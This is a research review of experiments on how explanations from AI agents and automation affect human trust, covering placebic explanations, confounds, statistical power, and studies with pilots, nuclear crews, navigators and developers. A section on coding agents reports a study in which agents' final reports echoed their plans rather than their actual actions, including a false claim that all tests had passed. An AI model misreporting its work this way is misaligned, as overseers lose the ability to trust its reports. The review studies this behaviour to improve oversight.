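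*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether software could get the same response. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw real ones that described what the app calculated and how certain it was. The other ten saw placebic ones, which have the form of a reason but no content, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

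| | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

If empty reasons can have this effect, a study that only compares real explanations with no explanation can't show whether people responded to the content. But the experiment is so small that chance alone would produce a difference as large as zero salads versus four about one time in 11.

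The empty explanations also had some content. One gave a worthless reason but still promised a good outcome, saying that people would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, while those who chose it after real explanations mentioned the app's high certainty. The salad choices may therefore show that people respond to claims of quality rather than to any sentence containing "because".

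Later results on empty explanations are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises several experiments, including one in which empty explanations raised trust when people thought a human had written them but not when they thought a machine had. In another, empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. The paper also reports its own study with chess puzzles, in which people did better on tests after explanations they could act on than after empty ones. A scored test can therefore distinguish between explanations that people might rate as equally satisfying.

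Eiband and colleagues recommend an empty explanation as a baseline, alongside or instead of no explanation. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used such a control and found that the presence of a text, not its content, raised readers' confidence. The readers were language models, so this is not evidence about human trust. A good empty explanation for people should match the real one in length and style, which makes it hard to write. One option is to show a real explanation from a different case.

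This swap would not suit every agent. If the scout robot reported voices its microphone had picked up in another building, the message would be false rather than uninformative, and a teammate who believed it would be worse off than one who read nothing.

### Facts about the task

An explanation can also help because it gives operators facts the comparison group lacks, such as the scout robot's microphone readings, the terrain zones on Boyce and co-workers' display, or the game knowledge in Madumal and co-workers' graphs.

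This is no reason to withhold the facts from operators, but if the facts alone produce the effect, a sensor panel or an ordinary map would help as much as an explanation, and designers should not conclude that people needed insight into the agent's reasoning.

*Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) distinguishes the effect of trust from the effect of new information for one-off warning labels on news stories. Trust in the labels did not differ significantly between people who saw an explanation of how the labels were produced and those who saw only the label (p = 0.33). The paper concludes that if the explanation made warnings more effective, it did not do so by raising trust, and suggests that people may have acted on the new information.

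A study can remove this confound by giving every participant the facts and only some of them the agent's reasons. Wright and co-workers came close to this in the convoy experiment, where every group received the commander's messages. Lukassen and colleagues followed the same principle. Their written explanations put a set of figures into prose, so they compared readers who had both the prose and the figures with readers who had only the figures. Testing the prose alone would have mixed the effect of the explanation with the effect of the figures inside it.

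### Extra time, novelty and carry-over

People usually become more familiar with an agent as a study goes on, and the effects of this can be mistaken for effects of explanations shown later. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, people rated an optimisation aid in a baseline phase and again in a phase with explanations. With explanations in the form of rules, the total trust score rose from 56.4 to 59.9. Familiarity also rose, from 2.0 to 2.4 out of 5, as did people's general propensity to trust machines, from 2.7 to 2.9, though explanations should hardly affect either score. If the baseline phase always came first, practice may account for some of the increase in trust as well. A control group that completed both phases without explanations would show how much trust rises with practice alone.

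Viewing time within a trial is also a confound. Participants who have an explanation to read look at the case for longer and may notice things they would otherwise have missed. Researchers can fix the viewing time for everyone, or at least record it.

Novelty produces effects that fade. In Rosenthal and Carter's experiment with the toy robot, any benefit of the explanation had disappeared by the third map. A practice run before the measurements removes the first few minutes of surprise, but only longer studies can show whether an effect lasts for weeks.

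When the same people use an agent with and without explanations, what they learn in one condition carries over to the next. For instance, a teammate who reads in the first mission that the camera often misses gunmen will remember it in a second mission without explanations. Suppose that explanations add 10 percentage points to accuracy, and that people who lose them keep half of this gain. The half of the participants who get explanations second improve by 10 points, while the half who get them first decline by only 5. The study then measures an average effect of 7.5 points instead of 10, even though the researchers balanced the order.

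The meta-analyses by Haag and by Schemmer and colleagues both left out studies in which each participant saw more than one condition, because the effects of one condition can carry over to the next. Such studies remain common in research on agents because they need fewer people. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, had 116 participants use every type of explanation it compared. Researchers with this kind of data can check for carry-over by analysing only the first condition each person saw.

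### Explanations that do not describe the agent

Researchers often write the explanations themselves. Silva and co-workers did so for their virtual agent, and the nutrition app calculated nothing. Such experiments show how people respond to explanations of that quality, but not whether software can produce them. When software does generate the explanation but does it poorly, a null result may be due to that poor quality and provide little evidence about explanations in general.

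Experiments with one-off aids suggest that explanation quality matters, though not always for reported trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* compared faithful explanations with random ones for classifiers that were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Neither kind raised reported trust at any level of accuracy. In their behaviour, however, people showed the most trust in the 76% classifier when its explanations were faithful, and the most mistrust in it when they were random. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans.

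In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations for an AI's guesses about which Eurovision songs had won. Fewer people followed the AI than when it gave no explanation, perhaps because the explanations gave them something to disagree with, as Winikoff's full explanations may have done.

*Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) therefore lists the correctness of explanations among the features that experimenters can deliberately vary. They should at least measure it. Zhang and colleagues did so by using their graph-based models to predict agents' actions in four games, and the predictions were right between 86% and 91% of the time. This tests only whether the models match the agents' behaviour. The researchers caution that their graphs do not recover an agent's internal reasoning, so a graph can predict an action correctly but misrepresent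 why the agent took it.

### Agents that write their own reports

The problem is worse with software agents, because the same language model does the work and describes it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* measures the result in 5,851 of developers' sessions with coding agents. It compares the plan the agent stated, the report it wrote at the end, and a log of its actions that other software recorded.

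On average, a report mentioned about one action in 11. Some omission is inevitable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But a language model that saw only the report could reconstruct only about a fifth of the log. Reports left out about as much whether or not the developer later had to correct the agent's code.

The analysis also scores whether a report is closer to the plan or to the log. The score is the share of the report's steps that appear in the same order in the plan, minus the share that appear in the same order in the log, so a positive score means the report is closer to the plan. For example, an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test, but actually reads the file and edits it twice. If its report lists reading, editing and running the test, all three steps match the plan and two match the log, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3.

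The median score across all sessions was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But scores tended to be higher the more an agent's actions departed from its plan (correlation 0.55). In those cases, the agent's report tended to describe what it had planned to do. One report stated that all tests had passed, although the log contained only text searches through the test files.

The paper does not establish how often reports are false. Its automatic check of individual claims agreed poorly with a human's judgement, and the paper draws no conclusion from that check. Drifting towards the plan does not mean that the work was bad, since departures from the plan did not predict whether developers later changed the code. The study also had no readers, so it does not show how the reports affect trust.

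An experiment on trust in autonomous agents can mislead if it compares people who read the agent's report with people who see only its result. The first group may be responding to a tidier account of the work than the log supports. To test this, researchers could take the same finished sessions and show some people the agent's report and others a summary generated from the log. Some sessions should contain known errors, so that the researchers can check which summary helps people find them.

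### Practice tasks and ratings in place of decisions

Operators have to decide whether to act on an agent's output, and rarely have to predict it. Prediction is a convenient proxy task, meaning a substitute for the real one. Buçinca, Lin and co-workers compared proxy tasks with real decisions in *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems* (2020). Participants judged the fat content of meals from photographs, with two kinds of explanation. Results on the proxy task did not predict results on the real decisions, and people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they decided.

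This was another one-off task, and it would be a mistake to discard prediction tests because of it. They are still a reasonable way to measure understanding, but they can't replace a test of whether people make better decisions. The apartment-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-workers suggest the same.

Gyevnar and Towers propose judging explanations by whether they change what people do. Besides prediction tests, they suggest three measures for people who work alongside agents.

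| Measure | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | The score a farmer and a soldier agent achieve together | A team may do well without any explanation |
| Conflict | How often the two block each other or attempt the same job | Hard to measure |
| Time taken | How long the team needs to finish | Noisy, and faster is not always better |

Gyevnar and Towers also recommend a baseline in every study, and suggest a plain description of the agent's next action. The driving simulator study by Du and co-workers lacked this condition, which would be a car that announces "slowing down" without saying why. Gyevnar and Towers would keep questionnaires as well, because people who are sure of a wrong belief about an agent may do worse than people given no explanation.

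### Agents that never fail, or fail absurdly

An experiment with an agent that never errs, such as the car in the driving simulator, can record only whether trust went up or down. The classifier that was right 3% of the time had the opposite problem, because its poor record left no room for an explanation to change trust. A chatbot that says the sky is brown is no better as a test.

The useful range lies between these extremes, where people without explanations catch some of the agent's errors but not nearly all. A small pilot study can find this range. The errors should also resemble ones the agent would really make. Some correct outputs should look suspicious, or participants will learn to reject anything unusual.

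### Small groups and many outcomes

Small experiments often miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they detect. Suppose explanations truly raise trust by 0.4 standard deviations, the size implied by Atf and Lewis's pooled correlation. An experiment with 15 people per group, as in the study by Boyce and co-workers, has less than a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect of that size. The observed difference must be at least about 0.75 standard deviations to reach significance, so any significant result will be almost twice the true effect or more.

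Measuring many outcomes makes a false positive more likely. If explanations do nothing and researchers test ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Outcomes in real studies tend to be related, which lowers this figure somewhat. Researchers can reduce the risk by naming one or a few main outcomes before collecting data and using a stricter threshold for each.

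Null results need as much care. Lukassen and colleagues decided in advance that a change of less than about 20% in the odds of a right answer was too small to matter. They would conclude that there was practically no effect only if at least 95% of the probability in their statistical model fell within that range. In one comparison only 35% did, so they could not call the difference negligible, even though it was not significant. Many null findings on trust in agents are probably just as inconclusive, and few of the papers report a calculation that would show whether the effect was negligible.

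### A design for the scout robot

An improved version of the scout-robot experiment could remove most of these problems. It would cross three kinds of message with two levels of reliability, giving six groups. After a practice mission that doesn't count, each participant would work with one robot for three missions of eight buildings each.

One robot would be wrong about two of the 24 buildings and the other about six, each time by calling a dangerous building safe. Participants would lose points for a fatal mistake instead of restarting the mission, so that everyone would encounter the same errors. All participants would see the same panel of raw sensor readings for the same length of time. In some buildings the readings would conflict even though the robot was right.

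| Message | Text beside the sensor panel |
|---|---|
| None | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
| Empty | The same, then "I reached this view by assessing the doctor's office with my sensors." |
| Explanation | The same, then "My camera found no gunmen, and I gave my microphone little weight." |

The robot's software would fill in the explanation from the quantities that determined its declaration, so the explanation would be faithful. Everyone would have the readings, so the explanation would add only how the robot used them. The instructions would not mention explanations.

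The researchers would commit to three main outcomes beforehand, each comparing the explanation with the empty message:

1. reported trust, averaged over both robots;
2. the gap in trust between the better robot and the worse one;
3. the share of the worse robot's six wrong declarations that people reject.

Better designs would report how often participants reject the agent's correct declarations alongside how often they catch its errors. A participant who wears protective gear in every building catches every error, but also rejects every correct declaration that a building is safe.

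With three outcomes, a sensible threshold for each is 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The number of people needed for each kind of message is then roughly

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations, z₁ is 2.39 for this threshold, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a rise in trust of 0.4, n is 2 × 3.23² / 0.16, or about 131, which the two robots share. Seventy people in each of the six groups, 420 in all, would be slightly more than enough.

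With the same 420 people, the study could detect a change of about 0.8 standard deviations in the trust gap. This estimate is less precise because it combines four group averages, each with its own error. The study could also detect whether people catch one more of the six errors on average, if the share caught has a standard deviation of about 0.3. Wang and co-workers had to drop one participant in eight for incomplete data, so recruiting 480 would be prudent.

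If the effect were half as large (d = 0.2), detecting it would take four times as many people, nearly 1,600. Detecting an effect of 0.09, the size that Haag found for decision accuracy, would take almost 7,800, slightly more than took part in all the experiments behind that estimate.

The pattern of results would separate explanations of the effect that most existing studies leave mixed together.

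| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Trust is equally high with the empty message and the explanation, and lower with neither | People respond to being given a reason, whatever it contains |
| The explanation raises trust equally in both robots | The content persuades people but doesn't help them judge the robot |
| The explanation widens the trust gap | Trust matches reliability better |
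| People catch more errors, and trust stays the same | The explanation helps without working through trust |

The first row requires a group with no added message, and that group also helps prevent a misreading of the other rows. Reading twenty-four empty messages could irritate people and lower their trust, making the real explanation look good only by comparison. Researchers could check for this by testing whether trust was lower with the empty message than with no message.

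## Whether results hold for trained operators

In the scout-robot experiment, people recruited online played the role of soldiers' teammates. Many of the other experiments used students. Trained operators differ from both groups in ways that could change how explanations affect them.

Trained operators already know the task. The causal explanations in the StarCraft II experiment may have worked mainly by teaching people the game, and a professional player would have learned little from them. Expertise can also make an explanation more useful. A pilot who reads that an agent changed course to avoid fog can judge whether the fog matters, check the claim against instruments or ask a colleague. But pilots have other duties, while a student in a laboratory usually has one task and a quiet room. An operator's mistakes can also kill people or end a career, which gives the operator a strong reason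 to check explanations. An operator who has worked with the same agent for a year may know its weaknesses better than any explanation could describe them, or may no longer read the explanations.

These differences have opposite effects, so lay samples can make explanations look either better or worse than they would to trained operators. Lay samples suit some agents. For example, people who have a web agent book museum tickets get no training, and online workers represent them fairly well. It is least certain that results from lay samples hold for operators of aircraft, ships and power plants.

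Research on automation has long relied heavily on students. Jamieson and Skraaning note that only four of the 18 studies in a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues included anyone else, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The meta-analysis examined how much work automation takes over, not explanations, but it shows how a conclusion can fail to transfer to trained operators. Its results led researchers to expect that people lose track of the situation as automation does more, but in a full-scope simulator experiment with licensed nuclear crews, the operators' awareness of the situation improved.

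### Army pilots with and without an explanatory panel

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 rated US Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. The aviators did four simultaneous tasks in a desktop program that imitates the demands of a cockpit. They responded to warning lights, retuned a radio when they heard their call sign, kept a drifting circle on a target and kept two fuel tanks near a set level. The software estimated their workload (the mental effort the tasks demanded) from the combination of tasks under way. When the estimate was too high, it either offered to take over a task or simply took it over. When the estimate was too low, it handed a task back. It did the tasks about as well as a novice, with target scores of 80% to 85%.

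The transparent display had an extra panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would step in. Aviators could also use the panel to change some of the automation's rules. The opaque display had only a set of switches. In the voluntary version, a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff and the aviator decided whether to make it. In the forced version, the software made the handoff and the aviator could not overrule it. Every aviator worked for ten minutes with each of the four combinations of display and version, in balanced order.

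The researchers also measured situation awareness, the combination of perception, comprehension and projection that the SAT model is based on. They froze the program at intervals and asked, for example, which tasks the software had recently taken over.

Vogl and colleagues report that the transparent display increased workload (p = .002), reduced situation awareness (p = .005) and did not reliably raise trust (p = .098). Voluntary handoffs increased trust more (p = .002) and improved comprehension. They advise Army aviation to use opaque displays with voluntary handoffs by default, and to show explanations only during training, in quieter phases of flight or when a pilot asks for them.

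The published averages only partly support this. The table gives some of them, with reversed scores flipped so that a higher task score means better performance.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
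| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Trust in the system's performance (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.14 | 4.03 | 4.24 |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

The aviators did not report more workload with the transparent display. Their ratings on the NASA Task Load Index, the standard workload questionnaire, averaged 61.0 with it and 61.4 without it (p = .765). Of the ten measures in the workload analysis, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed reliably, and by these figures both were better with the transparent display. The p-value of .002 comes from a test of all the measures combined, which can show that the displays differed but not which was better.

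A reversed sign may explain the contradiction. Vogl and colleagues flipped the performance scores so that higher numbers meant more workload, but then seem to have interpreted high values of a formula that used the flipped scores as good performance. The published table may instead be wrong and the conclusion right. Until someone determines which explanation is correct, the study is poor evidence that explanations burden pilots.

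The situation awareness results have the same problem. Projection was more than twice as high with the transparent display (0.63 against 0.29, p < .001), although Vogl and colleagues write that the opaque display improved it. Comprehension was indeed lower with the transparent display (0.70 against 0.78, p = .006), mostly when handoffs were forced.

The evidence on handoffs is sounder, but it shows less about trust than the summary suggests. Neither part of the trust questionnaire differed reliably between voluntary and forced handoffs. The only individual measure that did was eye tracking on the fuel task. While that task was automated, aviators spent about 13% of their gaze on it with voluntary handoffs and 26% with forced ones (p = .049). The researchers count less watching as more trust, but aviators whose task has been taken away may look at it to find out what changed, which those who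 have just handed it over already know. It is also sensible to watch automation that scores about 80%. Since the automation's reliability never varied, the experiment cannot show which group's trust was better calibrated.

With 24 people trying every version, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.6 standard deviations of the within-person differences, so this one could easily have missed a modest effect of the panel on trust. The aviators were also experts at flying but had practised only briefly with this automation. An extra panel may demand attention from a beginner that it would not demand after months of practice.

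The panel was also an unusual kind of explanation. It showed aviators why the software would take over a task but did not help them judge how well the software then did it. The panel also let them change the rules, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of more information from the effect of more control.

The advice to default to opaque displays therefore doesn't follow. On most rows of the table, the transparent display with voluntary handoffs did at least as well as the recommended combination. The advice on voluntary handoffs has better support, since they came with higher comprehension (0.84 against 0.64, p < .001) and much better radio scores (69 against 44, p < .001). However, people who flip the switches themselves will find it easier to remember which tasks the software took over. Vogl and colleagues did not test offering explanations on request, which might seem a safe compromise.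 In an experiment with uncrewed vehicles, people did not use an aid more accurately when they chose how much explanation to see than when the amount was fixed.

### Nuclear crews

A real cockpit is more complex than four tasks on a desktop. The three experiments in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) came closer to working conditions. Their participants were licensed operating crews, who worked in a full-scope simulator that reproduces a nuclear plant's whole control room.

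In the first two experiments, displays showed what component-level automation was doing, and crews performed better with them. This automation includes controllers, protections and interlocks (which block an action under certain conditions). In the third experiment, a more agent-like system carried out the steps of operating procedures, and separate displays showed what it was doing, but these displays did not improve performance. Skraaning and Jamieson warn designers not to assume that what works for components will work for agents.

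The failed replication matters more to the question of autonomous agents than the two successes. It may have failed because a system that follows written procedures does what a trained crew already expects, so watching its steps adds little. Component automation, by contrast, acts out of sight, so a display gives the crew information they could not otherwise have. If an interlock is keeping a pump from starting, for example, a crew that cannot see this may waste minutes looking for a fault. The displays also differed between the experiments, and a separate agent display may have been harder to use. The results do not distinguish between these reasons.

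Hidden automation can harm trained operators. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) discusses the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners, whose designers had deliberately hidden an automatic flight-control function from pilots. This is a reason to tell pilots that a function exists, but it doesn't by itself justify explaining each of its decisions.

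### Ship navigators

The most favourable results from trained people come from shipping. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the decisions of a system that steers a ship clear of other vessels and the shore. The study used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four versions of the display varied how much navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and the data it had used.

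More transparency improved navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. Navigators generally understood less in complex traffic, but when they were shown more information, they understood the system's reasoning as well as they did in simpler traffic. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution where decisions are urgent.

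The way the display was designed may have contributed to its success. According to van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what they need to know to avoid collisions, then developed the display in workshops with five. Few of the student experiments began by studying operators' work.

The navigators only had to interpret the display, so they could give it their full attention, whereas the Army aviators had four other tasks. A navigator on watch also has to attend to a radio, a radar and a crew, and extra seconds spent reading the display take time from those duties. The experiment tested whether people understood the system, but not whether they trusted it appropriately or took over when it was wrong.

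In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) added information to a display in layers. Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next, but the layers did not improve every level of situation awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. Someone who understands a plan well may be more inclined to let the system carry it out, which is desirable only if the plan is good.

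### Air traffic controllers judge the agent's work

Experts can also use an explanation to find fault. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two agents direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules and decides one instruction at a time, while Falcon works out the best plans for a group of aircraft together. For any aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that the agent had taken into account, and for Falcon it also drew the planned routes. The researchers worked with controllers to choose this information, which matches how controllers think about traffic.

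The controllers judged the agents as they might judge a colleague, by whether the agents attended to the right aircraft and made good plans. Hawk, for example, treated one aircraft as a threat to another because it was catching up from behind. The controllers objected that the speed difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that rate the gap closes by one nautical mile every five minutes, which leaves plenty of time to act. They also could not see why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that they would have returned to its own navigation. Falcon's complete plans had advantages, but one comment was that they gave controllers "a lot to interpret".

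Controllers trusted an agent less when they saw it repeat a mistake. A lay participant looking at the same display would not know that a difference of 12 knots is small, and might have found the marked aircraft reassuring. Explanations could therefore calibrate experts' trust better than lay people's, because experts can recognise a bad reason.

Experts can also be wrong about an unfamiliar method. Procter and colleagues note that an agent may be both transparent and safe and still not win controllers' trust, because it does not work to their standards. Those standards may reflect dangers the agent's designers overlooked, or they may reflect how much a person can keep in mind. In the second case, a controller who rejects one of Falcon's efficient but unusual plans would be under-relying on it. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to compare controllers' judgments of the plans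 with how the plans turned out.

These findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part. Nobody watched the agents without the added information, so controllers might have reached the same opinion of Hawk from its instructions alone.

### Developers and the agent's plan

Software developers are among the first professionals to supervise language-model agents every day. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most had at least seven years' programming experience, and 12 used agents daily.

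Five of the developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do, or had done. They put effort into drafting the plan with the agent, then judged the work largely by how good the plan looked. One said of the steps between plan and result, "I don't care what it does in between." Relying on the plan saves a lot of reading, but it assumes that the agent follows the plan. Another of the five had seen agents forget important technical decisions within hours of making them.

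The assumption is risky because agents do depart from their plans, and *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* found that when this happens, their final reports still tend to resemble the plan. A developer who approved the plan may take a matching report as confirmation that the agent followed it, although the same agent wrote both and neither is a record of what it did.

The developers also took other shortcuts by treating passing tests as proof that code was correct, skimming summaries for anything odd, and deferring to the agent on subjects they did not know. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Developers are experts in only some languages, so those who supervise an agent that can work in any language will often have to review code outside their expertise.

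Other research suggests firmer control. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, concludes that professionals do not simply trust agents and skip careful review. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers concentrated their supervision on the planning stage. Some kept the plan in view while the agent worked because they did not expect the agent to remember it. These findings are compatible with the interviews. Developers control agents closely at the start but differ in how much they check afterwards, partly depending on the stakes. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees approved every line of code for serious projects, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

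Interviews can show that developers check only an agent's plan, but not how many errors they miss as a result. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked for the same company as the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which may be why they rarely watched the agents work. Checking only the plan is more dangerous when a task takes an agent a day, because the agent has more time to depart from the plan.

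Years of delegating to agents may also weaken the skills professionals need to supervise them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, citing the developer interviews. They build on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that operators get less practice as a machine does more, and so are less prepared when they have to step in. One interviewed developer described having only a "surface level" understanding of code an agent had written, and struggled to change something as small as a font size. This is a position paper, and the interviews did not track anyone's skills over time. If its argument is right, though, an experiment with today's experts may overstate how well the same people will use explanations after several years of delegating.

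### What the reviews counted

Several reviews of whether transparency helps operators have conflicting findings. Most cover students as well as professionals, and they cover performance and workload more than trust.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed the five studies then available, including the convoy experiments with RoboLeader. Adding the agent's reasoning to its recommendation generally improved performance. In a study by Mercado et al., it raised the rate of correct acceptance of the agent's advice by 11%, to 87%, and adding uncertainty raised the rate only to 89%. In other studies, additional information made performance worse. Trust followed no clear pattern. Mercado et al. found that it rose only when the agent also stated its uncertainty, while Selkowitz et al. found that adding reasoning raised trust but adding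 uncertainty did not.

Van de Merwe's thesis includes a later review of 17 experiments, which found a trend towards better situation awareness and performance. Other researchers cite *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) as evidence that transparency can improve decisions without requiring more time or effort. But Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

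| Review | Studies | Performance | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskara | 5 | Better with reasoning, sometimes worse with more | No clear change |
| Skraaning and colleagues | Tests of the SAT model up to 2020 | Sometimes as the model predicts | Mostly weak or no effects |
| Van de Merwe's review | 17 | Trend towards improvement | No added cost when people supervise an agent or respond to its proposals |
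| Rajabiyazdi | 10 | No average improvement established | Not part of this analysis |

Differences in method explain part of the disagreement over performance. A reviewer who reads 17 experiments and finds more benefits than harms can fairly report a trend. A meta-analysis tests whether the average effect differs from zero, given how much the studies vary, and this is hard to show with few studies. Suppose the true effect varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even if ten studies each measured their own effect perfectly, the average would have a standard error of 0.5/√10, or about 0.16, and would have to exceed roughly 0.3 to be distinguished from zero. Rajabiyazdi's result is therefore compatible with a useful benefit in many settings, as well as with no benefit on average.

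The disagreement over workload has more to do with whether the explanation replaces work the operator would otherwise do. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) describes a trade-off in which transparency increases both trust and workload, but also cites a study in which workload did not have to rise. In the uncrewed-vehicle experiment *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, more transparency improved participants' workload ratings. Those participants had to compare the vehicles anyway, so seeing the aid's comparisons could save them work. For an operator busy with another task, an explanation is one more thing to read. A review that averages results from both kinds of operator may find no change in workload, even though the explanation helped one group and burdened the other.

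The studies also use the same labels for different displays. Skraaning and colleagues found that researchers testing the SAT model had put the same kind of information at different levels, sometimes within a single design, and they thought it was too early to call the model validated. An average for "level 2 transparency" can therefore combine results for a short reason, a bar chart and a table of weights. A ship designer would learn more from one experiment that tested navigators with a similar display than from that average.
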